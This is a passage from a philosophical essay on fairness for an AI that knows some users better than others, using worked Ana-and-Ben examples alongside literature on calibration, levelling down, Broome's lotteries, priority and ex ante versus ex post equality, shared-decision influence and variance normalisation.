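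The reply does not successfully defend strict equality, because Hedden needs only one counterexample. If the game were repeated, room B's bad luck would add up, which might be a reason to compensate the people there, but their coins would be no easier to predict. The counterexample does not refute the priority rule. The predictor already uses every label in the coin case, so nobody could improve the predictions for room B, and the predictor would satisfy Lazar and Stone's principle even if the people in room B were disadvantaged. Ben's case is different because the AI has only partly read his coin's label.

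Calibration doesn't reveal this difference. Among people whose interest the AI estimates at 0.5, the true average is 0.5, both for those who have given one answer and for those who have given nine. The AI is therefore calibrated for both Ana and Ben. But it would also be calibrated for Ben if it ignored his answer and estimated his interest at 0, the population average. Hedden himself thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

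### Ignorance and unpredictability

Real groups may resemble the two rooms. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied the best predictor possible with the available information, which gives the true probability of the outcome for each combination of recorded features. They considered several ways groups can differ, such as in how common certain features are or in how the features relate to the outcome. None of these settings guaranteed that the best predictor would perform equally well for every group, even with unlimited and perfectly representative records.

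They also tried to measure how much of an observed gap such differences explain, by reweighting the whole population to resemble each group and comparing performance again. In US census survey data, differences in people's recorded features explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting whether someone earned over $50,000 than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. As Pfohl and colleagues point out, the method can't distinguish a gap that would remain under the best predictor from one that exists because the model fits an underrepresented group badly. This limitation is serious because a developer who relied on the method alone could excuse the errors that Lazar and Stone want corrected.

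Machine learning researchers call the two sources of error *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, and *aleatoric uncertainty*, the randomness that remains however much data there is. In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023) propose a fairness standard for each type, under which a model is fair if that uncertainty is the same across groups. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by sampling many versions of a neural network and measuring how much their predictions differ. Their tests on synthetic data show that a model can pass the usual fairness tests even when its predictions are less certain for one group, and can fail them when its predictions are equally certain for every group.

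So far, all of the AI's error about Ana and Ben is removable, because 1/(n + 1) shrinks toward zero as the number of answers, n, grows. Now suppose that what is good for Ana varies randomly from day to day around her usual interest, with variance 0.4, and that the AI can't predict this variation no matter what it learns beforehand. What is good for Ben stays the same every day.

| | Removable error | Irremovable error | Total |
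|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable Ana, nine answers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Steady Ben, one answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changeable Ana, unlimited answers | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Steady Ben, unlimited answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows the totals are equal, so a standard of equal total accuracy is already met, even though the AI could easily learn more about Ben. A second answer from him would cut his error to 0.33 and so violate the standard. With unlimited answers from both, the AI could restore equality only by forgetting most of what it knew about Ben. A sensible accuracy requirement therefore has to apply to the removable part of the error, which is 0.1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben.

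The boundary between the two parts is not fixed. If the AI can ask Ana how she feels each morning, some of her 0.4 becomes removable, so a designer who rules out such questions has partly decided how unpredictable she is. Removing error can also require more answers from some people than from others. A person whose answers have a noise variance of 9 would have to give 81 of them before the AI knew that person as well as it knows Ana from nine. This error is avoidable in principle, but whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to avoid it is a separate question.

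### Accurate enough for the harm at stake

An alternative standard is that the AI must know each person well enough for what it is about to do. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) defends a standard of this kind. Every rule learned from data fits some people badly through no fault of their own, and usually nobody can tell in advance who they are. Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker therefore may not presume that the rule fits a particular person. When the risk of harm is high, they argue, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and impose the harm only when confident that the person is not.

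Whether a decision respects the right depends on three factors:

- Individualization is how far the rule takes account of the person's own circumstances.
- Uncertainty includes both the removable and the irremovable kind.
- Harm is what the decision could do to the person, and it determines how much individualization and certainty the decision-maker needs.

Individualization alone is not enough to justify a harmful decision. Cen and Raghavan imagine deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. The prediction could use every fact available that day and still be far too uncertain to justify the harm. Adding detail can even increase uncertainty, because the more closely a medical model describes a patient, the fewer similar patients there are in its data.

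The right doesn't require the rule to be correct. A court that sentenced people by flipping a coin would violate it even when the coin gave the correct answer, and a careful decision may respect it and still be wrong. Good average accuracy doesn't show that the right has been respected either, since a rule can be accurate on average without fitting a particular person. The paper criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* for this reason. The court accepted the use of gender in a sentencing algorithm because it made the algorithm more accurate, but the paper argues that the court should have asked whether the algorithm suited Loomis.

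To apply this standard to Ana and Ben, we need a limit on acceptable expected harm. Suppose the limit is an expected loss of 1. For music, with stakes of 1, the AI knows both people well enough. For a medical diet, with stakes of 5, the expected loss is 0.5 for Ana and 2.5 for Ben, so the AI may choose for Ana but not yet for Ben. After four answers from Ben, his expected error falls to 0.2 and his expected loss to 1, which meets the limit. Ben would then have no further complaint under this standard, even though the AI would still know Ana twice as well.

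The right is attractive because it concerns Ben's own situation, so nobody can satisfy it by making things worse for Ana. Cen and Raghavan connect it with dignity as recognition, which requires respect for what is particular about each person. The right also covers uncertainty that can't be removed, which an equality requirement can't do much about. If Ana is too unpredictable for a dangerous decision, the AI should not make that decision for her, however many answers it has.

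But the standard depends heavily on the limit, and Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to others. The standard also works best for decisions such as imprisonment, where holding back is the safer course. When an AI offers help, holding back can be harmful. An AI that declines to plan the diet of anyone it doesn't know well will turn away newcomers like Ben most often, and he may be worse off with no plan than with a mediocre one.

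### Throwing away Ana's answers

The AI could satisfy a strict requirement of equal accuracy by deleting eight of Ana's nine answers, which would give both estimates an expected error of 0.5. In personal service, this would serve Ana worse without helping Ben. Ana might want the answers deleted for privacy, but Ben's short record gives her no reason to want that.

Reaching equality this way is called levelling down. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the levelling-down objection famous. It holds that if inequality is bad in itself, deleting the answers makes things better in one respect even though it is better for nobody, which many people find impossible to believe. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default and that, as a result, enforcing equality between groups does avoidable harm to everyone involved.

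Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* how this can happen in medicine. They estimated diabetes risk from a US health survey of 18,000 people and assumed that screening does more good than harm for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. If doctors screen everyone above that threshold, they miss 1.7% of the white patients who have diabetes, but fewer than 0.1% of the Asian patients who do. Doctors could equalize the two rates at 0.7% by changing the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. But then some white patients would get screening that does them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would go without screening they need.

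The same study includes a case closer to deleting Ana's answers. A model without data on patients' race or ethnicity overestimates the risk of white patients and underestimates that of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. With such a model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would be screened when they could expect to be worse off for it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that there may be good reasons to keep race out of medical diagnosis, but leaving it out harms patients in every group.

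Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed system. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the disparities that the settlement measures, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's metrics measured parity between groups but did not require the system to keep reaching as many people. This system equalised exposure to ads, but a requirement of equal accuracy would have the same loophole.

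Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that egalitarians can resist the general form of the objection without giving up or seriously revising their view. The objection is persuasive largely because it assumes that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone, and Temkin rejects that assumption. Most egalitarians also care about more than equality, so they can say that deleting Ana's answers is better in one respect but much worse overall.

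Whether deleting eight of Ana's answers is worse than keeping them all depends on how much equality matters. Suppose we judge the AI by the sum of the two expected losses plus λ times the gap between them, so that lower scores are better. Keeping all her answers scores 0.6 + 0.4λ, and deleting eight scores 1.0. Deleting them is therefore better if λ is greater than 1 and worse if it is less. An egalitarian can avoid levelling down by keeping λ below 1, but then has to explain why equality never matters more than that.

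Another option is to add a condition to the demand for equality. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a comparison to how well off each group would be without any fairness requirement. If the condition is that the requirement may not leave anyone worse off, Ana keeps her answers, and the AI can reduce the gap only by learning more about Ben.

A rule of improving the worst estimate first avoids treating the gap in accuracy as important in itself. Some researchers already train models to maximise performance for the worst-served group. But that objective alone gives no reason to keep Ana's answers, because the larger error is 0.5 whether or not they are deleted. It needs a second clause saying that, among options equally good for the worst-served person, the AI should choose the one that is best for the next worst-served, and so on. Adding this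 clause rules out deleting the answers.

The rule should also rank people by removable error rather than total error. Suppose the changeable Ana has given nine answers and the steady Ben two, so that their total errors are 0.5 and 0.33. If the AI went by total error, it would ask Ana the next question and reduce her error by less than 0.01. Asking Ben instead would reduce his by 0.08.

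## The view that interests must be equally satisfied in expectation

On a third view, the AI treats Ana and Ben equally only if its actions give them the same expected loss, which they currently don't.

### Why the quality of service might be what matters

Ben can't see the weights in the AI's objective, and in personal service they make no difference to what he gets. He has more reason to care about accuracy, but mostly because of its effects. If the AI has a poor idea of his taste in wine but never chooses wine for him, he loses nothing. Equal accuracy also would not give him equal service if he had more to lose from a mistake than others did.

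A defender of equal weights can accept most of this, because Ben's loss matters on that view too. But wanting to be served well is different from wanting to be served as well as someone else. If Ana had never existed, Ben's expected loss would still be 0.5. The third view therefore needs a reason to think the comparison with Ana matters, and the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness offers one.

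### Broome on claims and lotteries

Broome uses "claim" to mean a reason for giving a person a good that is a duty owed to that person. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of children, who have a claim to their parents' attention. Someone who needs an onion for dinner, however, has no claim on most of the people who own one. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims should be satisfied equally, and stronger claims more than weaker ones, but weaker claims should still get some satisfaction.

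Broome's account makes fairness purely comparative. If a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients have equal claims to it, giving it to neither is perfectly fair. Broome doesn't recommend this, because he thinks there is a separate requirement to satisfy claims and that other goods can outweigh fairness.

Broome uses the theory to explain why a lottery can be a good way to choose. *Selecting people randomly* (1984) argues that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. If the doctor tosses a coin, the patients get equal chances, which is one way of treating them equally. But one of them still gets the whole dose, so the toss is less fair than withholding the medicine and fairer than picking a patient without a lottery. Piller thinks many commentators have misread Broome by taking a chance of the medicine to be a substitute for the medicine. On Piller's reading, equal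 chances matter because they are an equal way of treating people, whether or not a chance is worth anything in itself.

When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests giving the stronger claim a better chance. Brad Hooker objects that if one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, giving the second person even a one-in-a-thousand chance seems wrong. Piller replies that an unfair result counts as well as an unfair procedure. If the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, giving the weaker one no chance is probably more unfair than risking that it wins. At 90 to 10, the risk is more unfair, so the stronger claimant should get the good. Benefits can also override fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five without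 tossing it.

Suppose Ben's claim to good service is as strong as Ana's, perhaps because they pay the same subscription. The AI knows his interests less precisely than hers, so it satisfies their equal claims unequally. A lottery wouldn't help Ben, because choosing his service partly at random would move the AI away from its best estimate of his interests and raise his expected loss. Levelling down Ana's service would equalise their losses, but Broome could say that the benefit of serving her well outweighs the gain in fairness. His theory therefore allows the awkward but plausible verdict that the AI is unfair to Ben but should keep serving Ana well.

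Whether the AI has satisfied Ben's claim depends on what he has a claim to. Piller points out that Broome's theory leaves this open, giving the example of young and old patients who compete for a treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patients' claims are stronger, but if they have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. Similarly, the AI has fully satisfied Ben's claim if it is a claim to the AI's best efforts, but not if it is a claim to have his interests met. Broome's theory allows for unavoidable unfairness, since the doctor with one dose can't treat both patients. This counts against a possible objection that nobody can owe Ben service that the evidence doesn't make possible.

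### Equality, priority and the worst off

Equal satisfaction can mean at least three things. To compare these meanings, let a person's satisfaction be 1 minus their expected loss, so perfect service scores 1 and the service a stranger gets scores 0. Ana's satisfaction is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5.

*Strict equality* says that the gap of 0.4 should be as small as possible.

*Priority* says that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A simple way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's satisfaction instead of the satisfaction itself, a formula that Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, use to illustrate aversion to inequality:

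√0.9 + √0.5 ≈ 0.95 + 0.71 = 1.66

The square root function is concave, so its curve flattens as satisfaction rises. A small gain to Ben therefore counts about 1.34 times as much as an equal gain to Ana. If a developer could raise Ana's satisfaction by 0.10 or Ben's by 0.08, helping Ana would add more to the plain sum, but helping Ben would add more to the sum of the square roots (0.054 compared with 0.051).

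*Maximin* is the view that the lowest level of satisfaction should be as high as possible. On this view, a gain of 0.001 for Ben is better than a gain of 0.10 for Ana. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) compares Rawls with Harsanyi and observes that maximising the minimum protects people against extreme deprivation but ignores how welfare is distributed above the minimum.

In personal service, where the AI can't transfer anything and has no more evidence to gather, it can't raise Ben's satisfaction above 0.5 under any of the three. Strict equality requires the AI to reduce Ana's satisfaction to 0.5. Maximin ranks giving her 0.5 and giving her 0.9 equally, because the minimum is the same either way. Priority requires the AI to serve her as well as it can, which an AI with equal weights would also do.

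Priority is the easiest of the three to defend because it never favours making Ana worse off when nobody gains. But it isn't a view about equality. It gives Ben's gains extra importance because his satisfaction is 0.5, and it would do the same if Ana's were also 0.5. If Ben's complaint is essentially a comparison with Ana, priority leaves that comparison out. The choice between priority and equality may also depend on the case. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, argue for equality over priority in choices that affect which people will exist. They also think that we should distribute a combination of people's final well-being and their expected well-being, which raises the question of whether expected satisfaction is the right thing to equalise.

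### Prospects and results

The best-known argument for caring about people's prospects, and not only about results, comes from the economist Peter Diamond (1967), who directed it against Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. The first two rows below give his example, and the others come from Mongin and Pivato, with Ana and Ben in place of the original people. The coin is fair, and the numbers are utility levels.

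| | Heads, Ana / Ben | Tails, Ana / Ben | Expected, Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ana the prize | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Toss for the prize | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Small fixed gap | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Large gap, either way | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 2 |
| Higher average | 9 / 81 | 81 / 9 | 45 / 45 |
| Lower average | 25 / 64 | 64 / 25 | 44.5 / 44.5 |

In Diamond's example, total utility is 1 whatever happens, so Harsanyi's sum ranks the two options as equally good. Diamond thinks the toss is better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". He objects to Harsanyi's premise that the moral ranking follows expected utility. That premise implies that if giving the prize to Ana and giving it to Ben are equally good, tossing a coin between them is exactly as good as either.

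Harsanyi replied that we should meet at least as high a standard of rationality when we act for others as when we act for ourselves. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Sen answered that he did not think a higher standard of rationality meant accepting this premise. Harsanyi also argued that Ana and Ben had already been through a "great lottery of life", in which each might have turned out to be the other, so a further toss adds nothing. This reply is more interesting, but it depends on treating a gamble over who someone will be like a gamble over what will happen to them. Mongin and Pivato cite work that rejects this assumption.

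Broome offers a way to keep the premise and still toss the coin. He treats losing after a fair toss as a different outcome from losing without one, so the table should give them different numbers. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see some truth in this, but they point out that Broome's proposal leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether we can do so without contradiction.

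The other rows show why equal prospects may not be enough. Ana and Ben have equal prospects with the large gap and unequal prospects with the small fixed one, but the small gap gives more equal results however the coin lands. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico prefer more equal results. As *Welfare-Based Ex Post Egalitarianism* explains, they think that policymakers should also consider how equal people's actual well-being is likely to be. In the last pair, both people have the better prospect with the higher average. But the lower average gives more equal results, and the square roots add up to 13 in either state instead of 12. Someone who ranks results in this way has to give up Ex-Ante Pareto, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) do in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*

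In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) raises a strong objection to looking only at prospects. Suppose a change in the climate will either help people at high latitudes and hurt those at low latitudes, or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. Either way, well-being will be distributed much worse than before. But if nobody's expected well-being falls, a standard of equal prospects implies that the change is harmless, even though it is certain to do harm.

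He also criticises the usual way of valuing equal results, which is to take a concave function of each person's actual utility, add these up, and average the totals over the possible states. This makes a society more cautious than its members want to be, even when they are all sure to share the same fate. He proposes instead to find, for each possible result, the equal level for everyone that would be just as good, and then to average those levels over the states. If the concave function is the square root, utilities of 9 and 81 are as good as 36 each, and 25 and 64 are as good as 42.25 each, so the second result is better despite its lower average utility. When everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the rule follows their expected utility.

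Ordinary judgments also seem divided. In an experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, people most often chose equal prospects beforehand and then switched to the option with the fair result once they knew how chance had turned out.

The same distinction applies to Ana and Ben even without a coin, because the AI's errors are partly a matter of luck. If its errors about the two people are independent, there is about a 27% chance that any one choice will suit Ben better than the corresponding choice suits Ana. Deleting eight of Ana's answers would equalise their prospects but widen the average gap between their actual losses from 0.47 to 0.64, because the AI would then make large, unrelated errors about both of them.

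Equal prospects can even make a fair result very unlikely. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) is about dividing goods of uncertain value. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. In one of its examples, a division that is envy-free in expectation has less than a 1% chance of being envy-free once people learn what the goods are worth. Another division, which is not envy-free in expectation, has a 99% chance.

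Maximin has two versions for the same reason. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) distinguishes the highest expected loss anyone faces from the expected value of the highest actual loss. If the AI deletes Ana's answers, the first stays at 0.5, but the second rises from 0.54 to 0.82. Maximin therefore gives the AI a reason to keep the answers if it is applied to results, but not if it is applied to prospects.

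*On the fair division of a random object* (2019) justifies fairness in expectation on the grounds that good and bad luck should even out when the same allocation decision is made many times. This argument applies to an AI that makes many decisions for the same people only if the luck in each decision is independent of the luck in the others. If the AI has misjudged Ben's usual interest and learns nothing more, it will make the same mistake every day.

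### Measuring satisfaction

Equal weights require only that we can compare gains and losses across people. If we added 10 to every score we gave Ben, the best action would stay the same. Equality and priority also require us to compare levels, because they depend on who is worse off and sometimes by how much. Mongin and Pivato note that Sen made this point about Diamond's objection. Maximin requires less than priority, because it needs only a ranking of levels. So a developer who could safely compare how much Ana and Ben would each gain from better service might still be unable to say which of them the AI serves better.

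The choice of scale can determine whether there is any inequality. When the AI has nine answers each from Ana and Ben, but Ben has five times as much at stake, his expected loss is five times hers. If we instead score each person from 0 for the service a stranger would get to 1 for perfect service, both score 0.9. This common scale makes satisfaction easier to compare but leaves out how much each person has to lose. That may do little harm for choices of music, but for medical diets it would hide the inequality that gave the view much of its appeal.

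We could also measure satisfaction against what the AI could attain instead of against perfection. Ana, whose needs vary unpredictably from day to day, loses 0.5 compared with perfect service but only 0.1 compared with the best service anyone could provide. Under this measure, the AI doesn't have to serve others worse to make up for Ana's unpredictability. But the measure also leaves out the loss her unpredictability causes, which Ana still bears.

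Some people's interests are hard to meet. Suppose the AI starts with no answers and can ask 20 questions. Suppose also that Ben's answers have a noise variance of 9 and Ana's have a noise variance of 1.

| How the AI divides the questions | Questions, Ana / Ben | Satisfaction, Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Same number for each | 10 / 10 | 0.91 / 0.53 |
| Highest total satisfaction | 7 / 13 | 0.88 / 0.59 |
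| Priority, using square roots | 6 / 14 | 0.86 / 0.61 |
| Strict equality or maximin | 2 / 18 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

Equal weights already favour asking Ben more questions, and priority favours asking him slightly more still. Moving from the priority division to the equal one lowers Ana's satisfaction by 0.19 and raises Ben's by only 0.06. With someone even harder to understand, strict equality and maximin would require asking that person nearly all the questions.

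Medicine faces a similar conflict, which Broome (1994) discusses in *Fairness versus doing the most good* with reference to the Oregon plan for rationing care and its treatment of disabilities. A person can have an equal claim to treatment even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. That claim is stronger when the extra cost comes from a disability than when it comes from an expensive taste someone chose to develop. A measure of satisfaction may therefore have to take account of why an interest is costly, which is hard for an AI to judge in Ben's case when it knows little about him.

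### Whose probabilities

Expected satisfaction depends on probabilities, and so far these have been the AI's own. Using them is harmless only if the AI is right about how much it knows. Suppose it has one answer from Ben and wrongly believes that the noise in his answers has a variance of 1/9 instead of 1. It then gives his answer a reliability of 0.9 and calculates an expected loss of 0.1, the same as Ana's, so it detects no inequality. But the true expected loss from acting on this estimate is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 if the AI had been properly uncertain.

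An AI can also be overconfident because it relies on a stereotype. If it believes that people like Ben hardly differ from one another, with a variance of 1/9 around the average, it will give his answer a reliability of only 0.1. It again reports an expected loss of 0.1, when the true figure is again 0.82. This time it trusts his answer far too little rather than far too much, but either error lets it satisfy the standard by its own estimates.

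A standard of equal expected satisfaction therefore can't rely on whatever the AI happens to believe. Fleurbaey assumes that the probabilities are the evaluator's best estimate, after taking into account what other people's beliefs reveal. That is a reasonable ideal, but averaging the AI's probabilities with Ben's would not achieve it. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people initially assign probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% to three possibilities. One then learns that the third is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Each is now 96% confident in a different possibility, and averaging their views leaves the middle one at 4%, although their combined evidence proves that it is true. The AI should combine Ben's evidence with its own instead of averaging their probabilities.

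Even with good probabilities, the loss we expect for a person can depend on how we describe that person. The AI may expect a loss of 0.5 for Ben and a much larger loss for the new user with the most unusual interests, without knowing that they are the same person. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle of making everyone's prospects better is not fully defined, and a principle of making prospects equal has the same problem.

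The most practical safeguard is to compare the AI's predictions with results. Among people for whom it reports an expected loss of 0.1, the average actual loss should be about 0.1. Overconfidence as severe as in Ben's case would be easy to detect with enough data, since about half of the AI's errors would fall outside the range it expected to contain 95% of them. But an average over all users can hide the problem. If the true expected loss is 0.82 for one user in ten and 0.02 for the rest, the average is still 0.1. Developers therefore have to check the predictions separately for people the AI knows little about. They also need to measure how well the AI served those people without relying on its own estimates of what they wanted. This will be hardest for users like Ben, who have told the AI little and may stop using it before reporting a problem.

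## Whether equal weights give equal influence over a shared decision

When the AI serves Ana and Ben separately, its ignorance of Ben's interests harms only Ben. In a shared decision, the same ignorance also benefits Ana, because a person's influence depends on what the AI knows as well as on the weight they are given in its objective. Influence here means how far the AI's decision moves, on average, when a person's true interest changes by one unit.

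### One thermostat for two people

Suppose that Ana and Ben, who share a thermostat, have independent interests, and that the AI again has nine answers from Ana and one from Ben. With equal weights, the best setting is halfway between the two posterior means. If Ana's true interest were one unit higher, her answers would on average be one unit higher too. The AI would then raise its estimate of her interest by 0.9 and the setting by half of that, 0.45. The same change in Ben's interest would raise the AI's estimate by 0.5 and the setting by 0.25. So Ana has almost twice Ben's influence even though their weights are equal.

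Each person's expected loss is the AI's expected error about them, 0.1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, plus a loss from compromise equal to a quarter of the squared distance between the two estimates. Averaged over everything Ana and Ben might want and answer, the estimates have variances of 0.9 and 0.5, so the squared distance averages 1.4 and compromise adds 0.35 to each person's loss. Ana's expected loss is therefore 0.45 and Ben's is 0.85, for a total of 1.30.

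Expanding the square (a − θ)² gives the same losses in another form:

expected loss = 1 + variance of the setting − 2 × influence

The variance of the setting is 0.35 for both people, so whoever has more influence has the lower expected loss.

If Ben had also given nine answers, the variance of the setting would be 0.45, and each of them would lose 0.55, for a total of 1.10. Ana therefore gains 0.10 from the AI's ignorance of Ben, which can't happen in personal service. She gains because the AI pulls its estimate of Ben's interest toward the population average, so his interest moves the setting less, while her influence stays the same. If their interests were closely related, this gain could turn into a loss, because Ben's answers would also be evidence about Ana.

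The closest parallel in the research literature is *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021), which considers hospitals that build one predictive model from unequal numbers of patient records. The usual method weights each hospital's estimate by its number of records, which gives the larger contributor a lower expected error. For Ana and Ben, this method would put 90% of the weight on Ana's answers, and the expected loss would be 0.12 for Ana and 1.72 for Ben. Ben's expected loss is much lower under equal weights.

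Donahue and Kleinberg also prove that small contributors have some protection. If the ratio of two hospitals' errors is larger than the ratio of their data, at least one hospital would do better by leaving and using only its own records. Ben would leave if he could, because a setting based on his single answer would give him an error of at most 1. But he shares the room, so he doesn't have that protection.

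### Giving Ben's estimate more weight

The AI could restore Ben's influence by giving his estimate a larger weight. If it puts weight w on Ana's estimate and 1 − w on Ben's, their influences are 0.9w and 0.5(1 − w), which are equal when w is 5/14. By the formula above, this weighting also equalises their expected losses.

| Rule | Influence, Ana / Ben | Expected loss, Ana / Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
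| Equal weights | 0.45 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Half correction (weights 6/14 and 8/14) | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Full correction (weights 5/14 and 9/14) | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Average of the raw answers, without shrinkage | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Equal weights, with nine answers from Ben | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 1.10 |

(The totals come from unrounded losses.)

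The full correction adds about 0.06 to the total expected loss, the smallest increase for any weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's answers that gives them equal influence. Dropping the shrinkage also makes their influence equal, but it adds far more loss because the setting then follows every random error in Ben's one answer.

The main argument for the correction is that it helps Ben, unlike levelling down in personal service. His expected loss falls by 0.17, while Ana's rises by 0.23. Ana's claim to keep her whole advantage is also weak, since 0.10 of it comes from the AI's failure to understand Ben.

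The advantage is more troubling when one rule governs many decisions. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) warns that a fixed rule may repeatedly side with some people and override others. It describes cases in which averaging people's preference parameters, the numbers that describe what they want, produces rankings that almost never match the one a minority prefers. A thermostat, by contrast, can be set to a temperature between the ones people prefer.

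The main argument against the correction is that it gives more weight to a noisier estimate. Noise in the answers accounts for 24% of the variation in the setting under equal weights and 36% under the full correction, so some of the influence Ana loses goes to noise rather than to Ben. Harsanyi's impartial observer would prefer equal weights because their expected loss is 0.65, compared with 0.68 under the correction. The correction also makes the weights depend on what the AI knows, which conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem.

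The price rises quickly as the gap in knowledge widens:

price = (r_Ana − r_Ben)² / (2 × (r_Ana + r_Ben))

If Ben had given no answers, equal influence would require the AI to ignore Ana's answers and set the room to the population average. This would raise their total expected loss by 0.45, because Ben's would fall from about 1.23 to 1 but Ana's would rise from about 0.33 to 1.

The half correction is easier to justify than either no correction or a full one. It halves the gap between the two losses while adding only about a quarter as much total loss as the full correction. It also leaves Ana at 0.56, almost where she would be if the AI knew Ben as well as it knows her, so she gives up little more than she had gained from the AI's ignorance about Ben.

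The right amount of correction may also depend on why Ben's record is short. Donahue and Kleinberg think similar error rates across hospitals are a reasonable goal when one hospital has little data because it has few resources. If it has little data because it made less effort, they think it may be reasonable to reward the hospital that contributed more.

Current AI systems often make this kind of choice without consulting anyone. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models two users' ratings of five options. In the main cases, one option had the highest combined rating, and another came out best when each option was judged by the lower of its two ratings. When the users didn't specify how to combine their preferences, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of these cases, and different models tended to favour different kinds of compromise.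 When the users said they wanted to make the trade-off themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked them to choose. An AI could do the same with the correction by telling Ana and Ben what each of them would give up under each setting of the weights.

### Equal say by rescaling utilities

Some philosophers have tried to give everyone an equal say by rescaling people's utilities. The best-developed proposal, variance normalisation, rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance across the options. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord present it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They work it out mainly for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they also intend it for comparisons between people.

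Suppose a room can be cool, medium or warm. Ana's utilities for these settings are 0, 1 and 2, and Ben's are 10, 5 and 0. The plain sum is highest for the cool room, at 10. Ben's utilities are five times as spread out as Ana's, so variance normalisation divides his by five, giving 2, 1 and 0. All three settings then tie at 2.

MacAskill and colleagues argue for using the variance. Someone whose utility is the same for every option can't affect the choice and so has no say. We can therefore measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from the nearest set in which every option has the same utility. Ordinary geometric distance from that set is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say requires equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to other rules, such as giving everyone the same range between their best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues reject the range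 rule because it gives too much power to anyone who rates nearly every option either very good or very bad.

The other argument borrows the idea of voting power, measured here as the expected gain in a person's own rescaled utility when their weight increases slightly. MacAskill and colleagues prove that variance normalisation is the only consistent rescaling that makes this gain the same for everyone.

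They would calculate the variance over all the decisions that might arise, not separately for each one. Suppose Ana cares ten times as much as Ben about the window, and Ben cares ten times as much as Ana about the music. If the AI rescaled each decision separately, any disagreement over the window or the music would be a tie, and both people could lose the thing they care about most.

Even in this broader form, the method has a serious drawback when we apply it to people. If Ben really does have five times as much at stake, dividing his utilities by five in effect cuts his weight to a fifth. That may be attractive if Ben is a utility monster, but much less so if he has more at stake because he has kidney disease. The method is easiest to defend when we have no other way to compare how much different people have at stake.

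In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that the method can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every moral theory under consideration. If the same problem arises when the method weighs people's interests instead of moral theories, the AI could make a series of decisions that leaves both Ana and Ben worse off than the opposite decisions would. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the question with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, is less confident than they are. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he describes their search for a principled method as in a certain sense a failure.

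### Rescaling estimates

The AI has only estimates of people's utilities, and rescaling the estimates has a different effect from rescaling the utilities themselves. Suppose the AI repeatedly decides whether to open a window. Let θ now be how much better off a person would be with the window open on a given occasion, negative if they would be worse off. As before, θ has a variance of 1 for both people, and the AI's reliability is 0.9 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben.

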